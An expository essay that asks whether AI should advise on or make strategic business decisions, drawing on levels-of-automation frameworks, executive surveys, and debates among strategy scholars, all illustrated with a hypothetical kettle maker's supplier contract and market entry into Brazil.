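# Should AI support or replace strategic decisions in organisations?

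## Strategic decisions and degrees of delegation

Organisations already leave much routine work to artificial intelligence (AI), such as forecasting demand or flagging unusual payments. Some of this software runs on large language models, which read and write text and can operate other programs. Strategy and important negotiations mostly stay with people, and opinions differ on whether they should. AI might only advise the people who decide, it might make the decisions itself, or an organisation might divide authority case by case. Comparing these positions requires knowing what makes a decision strategic and what exactly a company hands over when it lets a machine decide.

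### Three choices in one company

Suppose a company that makes electric kettles has to reorder cardboard boxes this week. By the end of the quarter, it has to decide whether to renew a three-year contract with its heating-element supplier. Its board is also considering whether to start selling in Brazil, where the company has no staff or distributor.

Reordering boxes is an operational decision because it is frequent and limited in scope, and the company can soon check the results. Entering Brazil is a strategic decision because it commits large resources, is hard to reverse, depends on what others do and takes a long time to show results. The supplier contract falls between the two. Five features account for most of the difference.

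| | Reordering boxes | Renewing the supplier contract | Entering Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Spare boxes get used next month | Binding for three years, with an early exit only at a price | Money spent on staff, certification and advertising is mostly gone if the company withdraws |
| Speed of feedback | A week or two | Months, as deliveries arrive on time or late | Years |
| Comparable cases | A hundred or more earlier orders | Perhaps a dozen earlier contracts | None, or one |
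| Agreement on the goal | Enough boxes at the lowest cost | Purchasing wants a low price, production wants reliable delivery | Directors disagree on whether the aim is growth or protection against a weak home market |
| Dependence on rivals | Almost none | Competitors may want the same supplier's capacity | Local kettle makers can cut prices or lock in retailers |

How easily a decision can be reversed affects how much harm a mistake does. With little feedback and few comparable cases, people and machines learn less from experience and may not be able to tell afterwards whether a choice was good. The company can try a new ordering method for a month and count how often it runs out of boxes, but it cannot enter Brazil repeatedly to compare the results. If sales there disappoint after four years, the directors may still not know whether to blame the plan, its execution or a badly timed fall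 in the currency.

People need to agree on the goal before they can define a good answer. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, an early attempt to sort management decisions by what computers could do for them, Gorry and Morton (1971) noted that a typical inventory problem has a clear test of success, but that managers facing less orderly problems may be unsure which test to apply.

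Researchers in strategic management put most stress on how a decision depends on others. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018) define strategic decisions by three kinds of interdependence: among the firm's own current decisions, between its decisions and those of other economic actors, and between decisions made at different times. The Brazil decision involves all three. It changes how many heating elements the company needs, it invites a response from local firms, and it makes later moves into neighbouring countries possible or rules them out. On this view, neither size nor distance alone makes a decision strategic. Leiblein, Reuer and colleagues (2022) apply the same test to international business and separate decisions that merely cross a border from those that are also strategic. Filling a single large order from a Brazilian retailer would cross a border, but it would hardly be strategic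 if it had no bearing on other decisions.

The five features usually occur together, but not always. If only one firm in the world made a suitable heating element, the supplier contract would be much more like the decision in the Brazil column.

### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, drew an older distinction in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, and non-programmed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. He meant these as the two ends of a continuum.

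The box order shows how complete a procedure can be. Suppose the company uses D boxes a year, pays a fixed cost K each time it places an order, and pays h to store one box for a year. Large orders save on ordering costs but fill the warehouse. The order size that minimises the two costs together, known as the economic order quantity, is

Q = √(2DK / h)

With 90,000 boxes a year, 20 dollars an order and 10 cents of storage per box, the order quantity Q is 6,000 boxes, or fifteen orders a year. If the factory uses 360 boxes each working day and delivery takes five working days, it should reorder when stock falls to 1,800 boxes, plus some margin for late deliveries. A clerk or a very simple program can follow this rule.

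Simon also split decision-making into phases. In the first, which he called intelligence in the military sense, people look for situations that call for a decision. In the design phase they work out possible courses of action, and in the choice phase they pick one. Gorry and Morton call a problem fully structured when rules exist for every phase. In their example, which is much like the boxes, stock below the reorder point signals the problem, a formula gives the answer, and nobody needs to deliberate over it. When rules exist for only some phases, they call the problem semi-structured and propose that the computer handle the phases it can while the manager handles the rest.

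According to Simon, a decision may lack a standard method because the problem is new, because its structure is elusive, or because it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. The last reason is different in kind, since a company with a good method might still want a person to look at the case because so much depends on it. In arguments about AI in strategy, people often confuse doubts about whether a machine can decide well with the separate wish to have someone take responsibility.

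Strategic decisions are also not always non-programmed. Gorry and Morton combined Simon's continuum with a classification by the management scholar Robert Anthony, who sorted managerial work by its purpose: setting the organisation's objectives, making sure that managers use resources well in pursuit of them, and getting specific tasks done. They classed factory location and the mix of tankers in an oil company's fleet as strategic but largely structured, on the ground that economic models mostly determine the answer. They classed deciding which job to run on which machine in a workshop as operational but unstructured, because in 1971 no good automatic method existed. Models may never have settled factory location that fully, since someone first has to decide what the factory is for. Still, calling a decision strategic does not by itself show that it is beyond formal analysis.

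The boundary between decisions made by managers and those delegated to a formula also shifts over time. Gorry and Morton recalled that well-paid middle managers once decided when to reorder stock, and that doing it well took real skill and could make a large difference to profits. By the time they wrote, a formula did the job better on average for standard items. They expected more decisions to be delegated as people came to understand them, but they did not expect managers to run out of work.

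Simon described a non-programmed response as one that relies on a general capacity for intelligent, adaptive action because no specific procedure fits. In 1960, only people had that capacity in practice. A large language model can now produce a response to a novel business problem without anyone having written a procedure for it, a complication that neither Simon nor Gorry and Morton had to face. How good that response is remains an empirical question, but the lack of a procedure no longer means that a person has to respond.

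### Ten levels and four stages

In decision support, AI informs or recommends and a person chooses. In delegation, AI chooses and acts within limits that a person has set, without approval of each choice. Both are regions on a scale that engineers described long before companies had much use for it.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control underwater vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Part of the problem was how much to leave to the computer, and they set out ten levels of automation. Later writers usually cite a condensed version:

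1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
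10. It decides and acts on its own, without regard to the person.

For a company, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because that is where decision support ends and delegation begins. At both levels the computer picks an action and a person can block it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because she is on holiday or busy, the company lets the contract lapse at level 5 but signs it at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told.

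So the scale mixes at least two things, who acts and who knows. Shneiderman (2020) raises a related objection, that a single scale forces more automation to mean less human control. He proposes two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, a purchasing system might conduct an entire negotiation while a manager sets the price limits, sees every offer as it goes out and can halt the talks. The ten levels have no natural place for that system, but they remain a convenient shorthand for what the machine may do before a person has agreed.

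Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a second refinement in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They pointed out that the ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, whereas automation can also take over earlier steps. They distinguished four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out.

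The supplier contract shows how much the level of automation can vary between stages. Software might collect three years of delivery records and current market prices without anyone asking for them, then forecast the cost of renewing against the cost of switching. These first two stages are almost fully automated. At the selection stage, the same software might only list three possible terms, and at the last stage a manager might write to the supplier herself. By contrast, an accounts system that pays invoices automatically once a person has approved them automates the fourth stage but not the third. A useful description of how automated either system is must therefore specify the stage.

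Automating the early stages of a decision can delegate authority even when a person makes the final choice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supply chains, counts interpreting and ranking information as a form of delegated authority in its own right. If the software shows a manager only three suppliers, she will not choose a fourth. She may keep the right to decide (formal authority) while effective control over the outcome (real authority) moves elsewhere.

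### Four arrangements for a supplier contract

Most practical proposals fit one of four arrangements. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) covers three of them in a bargaining experiment where the AI could serve as an Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate. The fourth, a veto, falls between advice and full delegation. Suppose the company pays 4.20 dollars for each heating element and the supplier wants 4.50 for the next three years.

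In the mildest arrangement, AI advises. The system reads the records and recommends a two-year renewal at $4.30 with a penalty for late delivery. The purchasing manager accepts, changes or ignores the recommendation, and nothing happens until she decides. Levels 2 to 5 of the scale all belong here, including the case where the system sends the offer itself after she approves it.

When AI critiques a person's proposal, the order is reversed. The manager first writes down her plan, say three years at 4.50 dollars, and the system responds that deliveries have been late every winter and that another supplier quotes less. She then revises her plan or keeps it. None of the ten levels describes this, since at every level above the first the computer supplies the options or the action. One reason to prefer this order is to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even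 when available evidence shows it is wrong. A manager who has already committed to a view can compare the output with it, though she may still ignore the critique.

When AI acts unless vetoed, the system negotiates with the supplier, reaches 4.35 dollars, and notifies the manager that it will accept at five o'clock on Friday. If she stays silent, the contract takes effect. She has a real opportunity to object if she gets two days and a one-page summary of the rejected alternatives, but not if she gets ten minutes and only the price. The veto also has to come before the commitment, because she could notice a bad order for the boxes on Monday and cancel it, but could not do the same with a signed three-year contract.

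Finally, at levels 7 to 10, AI acts alone, meaning that no person is involved in the individual choice. The system negotiates and signs within limits, possibly tight ones, that the company set beforehand. The manager learns the terms afterwards, perhaps in a monthly report.

A company can delegate different amounts to AI for different decisions, and even for different parts of one contract. It could let the system collect quotations on its own, have it advise on the price and require a person to sign. Zhu and colleagues note that coding assistants such as Claude Code already offer this choice as a setting, with modes that only plan, ask before each edit or edit automatically.

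### Agents, principals and mandates

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools. A chatbot asked about the heating elements would describe how to negotiate. An agent with access to e-mail and the purchasing system would request quotations, compare them, send the supplier a counter-offer and respond to the reply. Ordinary business software can also carry out long sequences of steps, but programmers fix those steps in advance. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish agentic systems by their ability to break a goal into tasks and revise those tasks as events unfold.

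An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Here the principal is the kettle company, though in practice the purchasing manager, herself a human agent of the company, speaks for it. An agent's mandate is the set of goals, limits and instructions that its principal gives it. For this contract, the mandate might be to renew for at most three years, pay no more than 4.40 dollars, insist on a penalty for late delivery, promise no exclusivity, and hand the talks back to a person if the supplier raises anything else. If the agent is a language model, the principal can often write the mandate in ordinary sentences as a prompt.

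A mandate sets an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority from autonomy, which is how independently the agent actually works. An agent with authority to sign million-dollar contracts might still consult the manager at every step, while an agent with authority only over boxes might never consult anyone.

They also describe how responsibility passes to the agent as autonomy grows. At the lowest level, the agent only executes, sending the messages that the manager has planned. At the next, it works out which tasks are necessary. Further up, it divides the overall goal into smaller ones, such as finding an alternative supplier before discussing price. At the highest levels, it interprets the goal by working out what "good terms" should mean for this company. In their account, a human owns the goal at every level.

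That last condition is easy to meet for the boxes, where the goal can be written as a formula. It is harder for the supplier contract, because someone has to decide how many cents a punctual delivery is worth, and purchasing and production will give different figures. For Brazil, the board might only be able to instruct the agent to expand abroad profitably at acceptable risk. The agent would then have to decide how much risk the directors find acceptable, and they may never have agreed on that.

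## What organisations delegate to AI today

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 broadly support the common view that companies hand operational work to AI and keep strategy for people, but the evidence is weaker than the survey headlines suggest. Most of the sponsors sell AI services, or products that AI systems need. Many questions also fail to separate managers who ask AI for advice from those who let it decide, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between surveys.

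### Where companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations answered in May and June 2026. Of the respondents at organisations with annual revenues above a billion dollars, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own and are built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models).

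The shares for single functions are much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade report on the same survey, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Manufacturing's last place is consistent with companies automating operations first, because factories have long run on robots and control software that McKinsey's definition of an agent leaves out. The definition would also leave out the kettle company's reorder formula. Surveys of agents therefore undercount operational delegation, since its oldest and most complete forms don't need agents.

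Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. All were directly involved in work on agents at organisations that were at least piloting them, so the results cannot show how common agents are. About 15% of the organisations had many agents working together at scale, 43% were extending agents across functions, and 42% had only tests or a few deployments. Organisations that were scaling agents did so more often in lower-risk, repeatable work with a quick return, such as customer service, IT and engineering.

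In the headline figures, "scaling" describes how widely a company uses agents, not how much authority they have. An agent that drafts replies to complaints and waits for a clerk to send them counts the same as one that grants refunds by itself. The figures also do not show negotiation separately, although some large buyers already let software settle routine terms with suppliers.

### AI in executives' own decisions

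*Decision Agents Bring AI into the Boardroom* (2026), by Schmidt, Heuser and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reports that under 20% of leaders counted decision-making as one of their main priorities for spending on AI. The figure apparently comes from BCG's AI Radar survey of 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, in 16 markets (BCG, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead*, 2026). Neither publication gives the wording of the question about priorities.

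Investment priorities are a weak measure of delegation because advice from a general-purpose chatbot costs very little. A board could consult one before every major decision and still rank decision-making low as an investment. Schmidt and colleagues report that, even among companies that consider decision-making a top use for AI, investment in agents for it was the lowest of any area, at 14%. They don't make clear whether this is a share of companies or of money. BCG sells a product called the Executive Decision Agent, and the article presents the low figures as a gap that such products should fill.

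The Capgemini Research Institute, part of a technology consultancy that sells AI services, asked a more direct question for *Inside the C-Suite* (2026). In August and September 2025 it asked 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, whether they used AI tools "to support or inform strategic, C-level decision-making". It defined strategic decisions much as strategy researchers would, with market entry, major investments and acquisitions as examples. Some 17% said they used AI actively, as standard practice at several stages of a decision, 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, and 31% were only experimenting.

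About 59% of these executives already used AI in at least some strategic decisions. When the institute asked about AI's main role, roughly seven in ten said it helped with documents or research, and 29% said it extended or challenged their strategic thinking. Only about 1% said it made strategic decisions, even under human supervision. In one to three years, 78% expected AI mainly to extend or challenge their thinking, but still only 1% expected it to decide without supervision. Because the question covered only AI's main role, it could miss an executive who mostly uses AI for research but once let it make a decision. Even so, these answers make widespread delegation of strategy unlikely.

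Executives use AI less in leadership meetings than on their own. Only 7% of the executives said that AI was in active use in all their leadership meetings, and 23% said it was in use in some. An executive may therefore bring AI-assisted views to a board that never consults AI as a group.

Deloitte's *2026 Global Human Capital Trends* reports a similar level of use, with 60% of executives saying they regularly used AI to support their decisions. The report's main survey covered more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries, and separate surveys covered workers, managers and executives. Deloitte does not say how many executives the 60% is based on. The figure covers decisions in general, so it would include an executive who regularly asks AI how to divide a travel budget.

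### Advice counted as decision-making

A survey by Confluent, a company that sells data-streaming software, seems to contradict all this. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% of the 200 British chief executives, founders and other senior leaders surveyed use AI to make most of their decisions. If that meant AI was choosing for them, British companies would have delegated far more than Capgemini's respondents expected to within three years.

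The rest of the survey suggests that AI advises leaders rather than deciding for them. According to ITPro, 79% of the leaders trusted AI to help them make complex decisions, and 46% relied on it more than on their colleagues' advice, which compares AI with an adviser. Another 70% said they second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with AI's recommendation, which they could do only if they had formed a judgement and still had a choice to make. Confluent's page for its report, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, adds that 59% of leaders still frequently rely on gut instinct. If this figure and the percentage who said they use AI to make their decisions both cover the whole sample, at least 21% of the leaders must have said both. That overlap is easier to explain if AI advises them than if it decides for them.

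The wording also shifts between accounts. Confluent's page omits "the majority of" and has leaders using AI "to make their decisions". Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* repeats the stronger claim, yet describes the report as being about the use of AI to support decisions. The choice between "make" and "support" probably matters much more than sampling error, which would be about seven percentage points either way if Confluent had drawn its 200 respondents at random.

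Suppose the purchasing manager at the kettle company asks a chatbot about the heating-element contract, agrees with its recommendation and signs. Capgemini would count this as using AI to inform a decision, while Confluent could just as well count it as using AI to make one, although neither her authority nor the chatbot's has changed.

Confluent's results still matter, because if leaders abandon sound judgements when a machine disagrees, real authority may be shifting even though formal authority is not. The executives Capgemini surveyed described themselves quite differently. When AI contradicted them, only 1% said they tended to follow its recommendation and 16% to override it, while 56% went back to the AI to explain their reasoning or rerun the analysis, and 27% took the matter to their team. The two results need not conflict, since people may second-guess themselves more than they admit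 when asked whether they simply obey.

A few survey questions cover decision-making authority. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,102 responses from 116 countries to a spring 2025 survey that *MIT Sloan Management Review* ran with BCG, which sponsored it. Only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems in their organisation had decision-making authority, and 14% agreed that AI systems worked independently of humans. In the same survey, 35% of organisations had adopted agentic AI. Many respondents in those organisations, it seems, did not think the agents had been given authority to make decisions.

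Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, on which delegation begins at level 6, make the difference between these questions easier to see.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Levels the answer could describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute | Using AI, at least selectively, to support or inform strategic decisions | 59% | 2 to 5 |
| Deloitte | Regularly using AI to support decisions | 60% | 2 to 5 |
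| Confluent | Using AI to make most decisions | 62% | 2 to 10 |
| Ransbotham and colleagues | AI systems having decision-making authority | 10% | 6 to 10 |

The first three shares are almost the same, and all three may largely describe people taking advice from AI. The levels in the last column are an interpretation, since respondents did not see the scale. Some who reported decision-making authority may have been thinking of a system whose suggestions people approve without much thought. The question also did not specify which decisions, so a respondent whose company uses software to approve small refunds could truthfully agree. One executive whom Ransbotham and colleagues interviewed described removing human involvement only for some low-risk uses.

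Strategy thus seems to lag behind operations much more in the authority given to AI than in the use of AI. The size of the gap is hard to estimate. Capgemini's 1% figure is for individual executives and AI's main role in their strategic work, while the 10% in the MIT–BCG survey is for whole organisations and any sort of decision, so comparing the two does not show that operational delegation is ten times as common. To estimate the gap properly, researchers would have to ask the same companies who decides, separately for operational and strategic choices, and none of these figures comes from such a question.

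### A forecast that lost a word

The technology research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would augment or automate 50% of business decisions by 2027. This includes both recommendations that a manager reads and rejects and purchases that no person sees, so the forecast would come true even if agents advised on half of all decisions and made none.

On the day of the announcement, Pollock (2025) reported Gartner's prediction correctly in the first sentence of an article for a technology trade site, but the headline stated that AI would automate half of business decisions. Deloitte later quoted Gartner accurately in its human capital report. Business Chief, a magazine for executives, then covered that report under the headline "Deloitte: AI Agents to Make 50% of Exec Decisions by 2027". This headline omitted augmented decisions, changed business decisions to executive decisions,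 and attributed the forecast to Deloitte. The article also stated that 60% of executives already rely on AI for decision-making, whereas Deloitte's figure was for executives who use AI to support decisions.

Even the harsher version would show little about strategy, because a count of decisions gives each one the same weight. The kettle company makes fifteen box orders a year. If it also decides on one supplier contract and on Brazil, it can automate 15 of 17 decisions, or 88%, by using a formula to order boxes. Gartner does not explain how it counts decisions or how many of its 50% would be augmented. In the same announcement, it makes a much more modest forecast for boards, which also concerns AI as an adviser. It expects that by 2029, 10% of boards worldwide will use AI guidance to challenge executive decisions that matter to the business.

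In the MIT–BCG survey, about 35% of respondents expected AI systems to have decision-making authority in their organisation within three years, three and a half times the share who reported it at the time. Such expectations may be too high. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year was about double the share who later reported that it had.

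### Reported use and actual decision rights

Surveys are best at measuring whether organisations use AI at all, but even this result depends heavily on the sample. *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government survey weighted to represent businesses by size and sector, found that one in six used AI. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Timing explains some of the difference, since the government survey's follow-up interviews took place between March and May 2025, a year before McKinsey's survey. The mix of companies probably explains more, because most businesses in any country are small, while IDM notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenues above a billion dollars.

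Changes within one survey are easier to trust than the exact percentages, provided that the respondents remain similar. The rise from 27% to 40% in the share of large organisations scaling AI is probably real, even if the exact figures are off. The UK government survey used a representative sample but could not capture shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

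The other survey findings rest on what people say about their own work. Half of McKinsey's respondents reported that AI helped them make better decisions, but McKinsey did not check the decisions. Executives may also have reasons to understate or exaggerate AI's role. Among those in Capgemini's survey who preferred not to speak publicly about using AI in decisions, 72% feared for their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong. An executive who has just spent heavily on AI may prefer to exaggerate its role. The sponsors' interests also differ. BCG can sell decision agents to companies that have too few, while Confluent can sell better data to leaders who already rely on AI. In Confluent's survey, 91% of leaders said they would be more confident using AI if it had real-time data, which the company's software supplies.

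Usage records depend less on memory and tact than self-reports do. Capgemini's researchers cite an analysis of work-related messages to ChatGPT in which 56% were requests to perform a task, such as drafting an e-mail or writing code, and 35% were requests for information or advice. These figures do not show who makes the decision. A manager who has ChatGPT draft a supplier contract, for example, has delegated the drafting but can still decline to sign.

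None of these surveys examined the rules and records that would show who may decide, such as signing limits, system permissions or approval logs. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from a few companies that have publicly given AI a seat without a vote. Capgemini's researchers report that two Abu Dhabi investment companies, International Holding Company and MGX, appointed AI systems as board observers, and that International Holding Company's expressly has no vote. The American investment firm General Atlantic added a non-voting system called Ada to its five-person investing committee. Ada's output matches the team's view 80 to 90% of the time, and the firm's chief executive could see it becoming a voting member within ten years.

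Ada's formal authority is therefore clear, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much real authority it has. The committee may have reached its view first, Ada's analysis may have shaped that view, or both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same figures. Telling these apart would require records of what each member thought before seeing Ada's analysis and how often the analysis changed the outcome. Many companies would have trouble producing even simpler records. In Deloitte's survey of 501 leaders, fewer than half of the organisations had defined how people and agents should work together, although all were already at least piloting agents.

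## The arguments for support and for replacement

General Atlantic gives its AI system a place on the investing committee but no vote, and strategy scholars disagree on whether such caution makes sense. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by seven panellists, whose answers range from a conditional yes to a plain no. The two ends are closer in practice than they sound, since Teppo Felin, who says no, would still leave much routine decision-making to AI, and Felipe Csaszar, who says yes, expects people and AI to make strategy together for the foreseeable future. They disagree on whether machines could, in principle, eventually supply everything that people contribute.

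### Theories that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make the fullest case for keeping people in charge. They object to the common view of decision-making as a process that turns data into information, then into a prediction that guides the choice. This view suits routine decisions, where the future resembles the past, but a strategist needs a causal theory, an account of why an action would bring about a result nobody has seen yet. She uses the theory to choose experiments, which produce data that did not exist before. At the start she has to believe more than the evidence supports, which Felin and Holweg call data-belief asymmetry.

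Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than fifty pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. A growing number of failed attempts supported his conclusion. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* guessed that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wrights knew this record, but they asked why each attempt had failed, split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. When their measurements of lift disagreed with earlier figures, they trusted their own.

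At the kettle company, the forecast for Brazil might be poor because most foreign kettles have sold badly there. Suppose one director thinks they failed because they only boil water, whereas people in southern Brazil who drink mate, a herbal tea, want it well below boiling. Sales records can't confirm her theory if nobody has sold a kettle with an adjustable temperature there. She could test it by putting five hundred of them in shops in Porto Alegre.

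In an essay for Chatterji and colleagues, Felin makes the stronger claim that a language model can offer nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how people have written about it. He argues that a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have called Galileo's astronomy wrong. Researchers in Zurich have since trained models only on texts from before a cut-off such as 1913, which could be used to test his argument. Felin also concludes that language models cannot reason about new problems, but he reports no test of this.

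Karim Lakhani, another panellist, replies that the Wrights built on thirty years of aviation research. He argues that most innovation recombines what people already know, and that AI can do this faster and on a larger scale. Felin objects that the possible combinations are nearly endless and mostly useless, so someone still needs a theory to decide which ones deserve attention. Lakhani also wants to compare AI with real experts, not with a perfect causal reasoner, and mentions a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities.

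The claim that AI cannot go beyond its data has become much less convincing. Felin and Holweg were writing about the language models of early 2024, which they describe as predicting the next word from past text. An agent with the right tools could now propose the Porto Alegre trial, order it and analyse the sales. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) points to AI systems that design proteins and generate new scientific hypotheses. However, these examples don't show that AI can tell which unlikely theories are worth a company's money.

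People may not be able to tell a delusion from a belief ahead of its time either. Felin and Holweg admit that this is hard to do in advance, and that they chose the example of flight "opportunistically". Langley believed in powered flight too. To show that executives' theories beat forecasts, researchers would have to record both before the outcome and count failures as well as successes. Felin and Holweg cite field research in support of theory-led business, including work by Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues, who taught some founders to treat their ideas as hypotheses and test them. Those trials compare founders with other founders, so they can show that theorising helps people, but not that a person's theory beats a machine's forecast.

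Research by Maxime Bonelli, summarised by HEC Paris, found that venture capital firms using AI got better at picking start-ups that survive and raise more money, mostly among those that resembled past successes. But they became less likely to fund breakthrough companies, such as those that go on to list on the stock market.

That can leave an organisation worse off even though it reduces mistakes. Suppose a fund puts a million dollars into each of a hundred start-ups. With AI, 60 survive and return 1.5 million each, for a total of 90 million. Without AI, only 32 survive, but two of them return 40 million each and the other 30 return 1.5 million each, for a total of 125 million. The kettle company is making only one decision about Brazil, so it cannot rely on a few large successes to make up for many failures.

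### Goals, unwritten knowledge and answerability

Even with a perfect forecast, the kettle company's directors would still have to decide whether they want growth or protection against a weak home market. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist on the panel, argues that companies work out their goals while they make strategy, as they ask questions, gather information and revise what they want. Unless someone follows those steps, nobody can check that the result still serves the company's aims. Mari Sako argues that AI can search quickly for answers, but someone has to decide what the problem is. A board that asks how to enter Brazil may have overlooked a better question about its business at home.

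This shows that people must choose the goals, but not that they must also choose the actions. A board could choose growth as the goal, cap losses at five million dollars and leave the rest to an AI agent. Hullman herself expects AI to help strategists spell out vague goals. But sometimes people learn what they want only by looking at the options. The directors may not know how much risk they can bear until they see a plan that could mean losing the factory.

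Executives also know things that nobody has written down. The purchasing manager may have noticed that the heating-element supplier's best engineer has left, or that its sales director promises early delivery whenever he is short of orders. Sako gives such knowledge as one reason why the last step, from analysis to a decision in a particular setting, is so hard to automate. Still, the manager could tell the system what she noticed and let it weigh her observations alongside the delivery records. This works much less well for unease that she cannot put into words.

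*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue containing the seven essays, lists accountability for the result as one of four conditions for delegating strategy, along with results that people can check, losses they can contain and goals they can specify. Chief executives already answer for thousands of decisions that subordinates make without them, so accountability may not require a person to approve each choice, but it does require someone to accept the mandate and its consequences. The comparison with subordinates has limits, because a chief executive can threaten to dismiss a careless manager, but there is no obvious equivalent for software.

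Some technology companies and their founders argue for support as a principle. IBM states in its published principles that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued in *Zero to One* (2014) that computers complement people rather than replace them. Both companies sell software to the managers whose authority is at stake, so they could be expected to say this whether or not it is true.

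Large companies disclose little about delegating key decisions to AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 risks from AI. Among the 100 largest, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 6% overreliance or unsafe use, and only 4% a loss of human agency, a category that includes handing key decisions to AI. The 4% figure is hard to interpret, because some companies may have overlooked the risk, while others may delegate no key decisions and see nothing to report.

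### Companies with the same adviser

Competitors that consult similar models may end up with similar strategies. Felin and Holweg argue that prediction tools available to everyone will probably produce similar results, whereas a strategy creates value because others did not foresee it.

Suppose foreign kettle makers can earn a total of 12 million dollars in Brazil, split equally among those that enter, and entry costs each one 3 million. If three enter, each earns 4 million and makes a profit of 1 million. If six enter on the same advice, each earns only 2 million and loses 1 million, even though the advice would have been right for any one of them alone.

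Some evidence from neighbouring fields points to narrowing. James Evans, a sociologist on the panel, reports that scientists who adopted AI tools gained far more citations while the range of their questions shrank. Hullman cites several studies in which language models produced less novel ideas than people did. Lakhani cites one of these studies, by Boussioux and colleagues, for its finding that people working with AI produced more valuable ideas than people alone. Both findings can be right, since a valuable idea need not be new. Each company might then do better by using AI's ideas, but if many companies in an industry did so, they might crowd into the same markets.

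Csaszar replies that companies can find uncommon uses for tools that everyone has. In 1995 internet access was spreading to everyone, but Amazon and Google understood better than others what it made possible. Felin and Holweg partly agree, since they advise each company to adapt AI to its own theories and private data.

Convergence is also a weak reason to prefer advice to delegation. Six boards that approve the same recommendation crowd the Brazilian market just as much as six agents would. People prevent convergence only when they depart from the advice. Companies copied each other's strategies, often with help from the same consultants, long before chatbots existed.

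### Clinical and statistical prediction

The case for replacement goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the person's file and often an interview. In statistical prediction, someone works out a formula from past cases and applies it mechanically to the new one. Meehl found between sixteen and twenty studies that compared the two methods, on outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how well a student would do. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

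William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and experts did so in 6 to 16%. The many near-ties also favour the formula because it costs less to use. The experts' level of experience made no clear difference. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview data, which is a reason for caution about relying on personal impressions of a supplier.

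### Noise in judgement

Part of a formula's advantage is that it gives the same answer every time. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the opposite tendency the subject of *Noise* (2021). They call the average error of a group of judges bias, and the scatter of their judgements around that average noise. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. Bias and noise both add to a standard measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error:

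mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the directors each forecast first-year kettle sales in Brazil. Their forecasts are 10,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 30,000, while a model's forecast is always 20,000 too high. Counting in thousands, the mean squared error is 10² + 30² = 1,000 for a single director and 20² = 400 for the model, so the model is much more accurate even though its bias is twice as large.

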